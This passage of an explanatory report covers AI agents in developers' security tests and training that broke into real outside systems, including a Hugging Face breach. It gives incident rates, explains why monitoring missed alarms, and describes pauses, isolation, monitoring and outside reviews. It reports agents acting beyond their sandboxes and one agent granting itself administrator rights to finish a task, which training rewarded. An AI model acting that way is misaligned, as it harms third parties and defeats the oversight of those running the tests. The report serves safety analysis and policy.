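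Attack tests are particularly hard to monitor. Irregular points out that their logs are full of suspicious activity by design, so ordinary security software flags much of what the model is supposed to do. The breaches also usually came late in a run, after hundreds of steps. These difficulties are another reason to monitor the network connection, where any traffic to a real company clearly shows that something is wrong.

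An alarm is also useful only if someone is ready to act on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The alarm of 27 June is the most troubling because responders correctly traced the activity to a test that was misusing the package service, but the test continued.

### How often do agents do this?

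Anthropic's first search found six bad runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Irregular puts the rate at fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. At AISI the rate was 10 in 122, or about 8 per cent, nearly 2,000 times Anthropic's.

The rates measure different things because AISI's agents all had an open connection and a hard task, while Anthropic counted every run in which Claude could have reached the internet. AISI's results also varied by model, with unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol and none of the 44 with other models. The runs were not fully independent, because some agents found and reused GitHub accounts that earlier agents had left behind.

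Even a low rate can produce regular breaches. Irregular typically runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release. At one breach per 10,000 simulations, a series of 5,000 would have a

1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 39 per cent

chance of at least one. The true rate may be lower, since Irregular gave only an upper limit, but a developer that tests several models a year would have little reason to expect none.

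Most of the cases come from developers' searches of their own records, and these searches can miss cases, as Anthropic's first one did. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial filter flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known breaches again and no others as severe. This is fairly reassuring, although known cases are easier to find than unknown ones. METR's *Update on Security* (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

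Sceptics can fairly object that developers had told most of these agents to break into computers, and that the agents often lacked the safeguards that customers' versions have. OpenAI found that adding the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products could reduce its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Anthropic reports that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked its first three breaches. The rates above are therefore not estimates for an office assistant.

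OpenAI's problems began in training tasks involving a spreadsheet and a protein file, long before agents in the security test broke into anything. In another training task, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the site had no option to set it. The agent gave itself administrator rights on the machine and changed the time. Training rewarded this, and such behaviour became more common as training went on. An assistant that lacks a permission it needs to complete a switching plan is in a similar position.

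Newer models may behave better. Anthropic simulated Mythos 5's situation, and in one version Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30 per cent of runs, and only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the result may not predict what they would do on a real network.

### Pauses, tighter isolation and outside reviews

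OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests after the alarm of 19 July. By 25 July it had ended all training and use of the research model mainly responsible, and it moved the model's weights into restricted storage. It also removed the package service from its research sandboxes and paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold when it published its findings on 26 August.

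The company is now building isolation that should hold even if agents take over one machine or supporting service. It requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all tool-using reinforcement learning and tests of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Pausing is now the default, whereas on 27 June the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. Thirty minutes is much shorter than the 13 hours the agents needed inside Hugging Face, but a faster attack could still finish before the pause.

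Anthropic has set conditions that outside testers must meet before they run its unreleased models without cyber safeguards. Its own tests now include a misconfigured task with no permitted solution. AISI is adding network controls and live monitoring, and will require staff to justify internet access for each test. OpenAI is training its models to report a broken task or stop safely. This training could remove some of the incentive to escape the test environment, but agents will still be given tasks that nobody realised were impossible.

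Outside reviews have so far depended on the developers' consent. Wijk and colleagues had six days for their review. They state that OpenAI's redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. METR's agreement with Anthropic runs for an initial eight weeks and includes access to employees, who may share confidential information. METR wants independent investigations to establish which training caused the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies address it. A full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

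One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. OpenAI also calls it a warning shot and accepts that it may have to slow the development of new capabilities until its safeguards catch up. Anthropic supports a coordinated slowdown that outsiders could verify. A company that pauses alone is at a disadvantage to competitors that continue, so coordination would make a pause much easier to sustain.

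The Record noted that the attack also raised questions about liability and disclosure standards. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, but a victim needs to know who attacked it whatever the intent. A legal duty to report such breaches promptly would help. The law should also require developers to state how many comparable runs they searched and how many had an open connection, because a list of breaches alone can't show whether agents are becoming safer.
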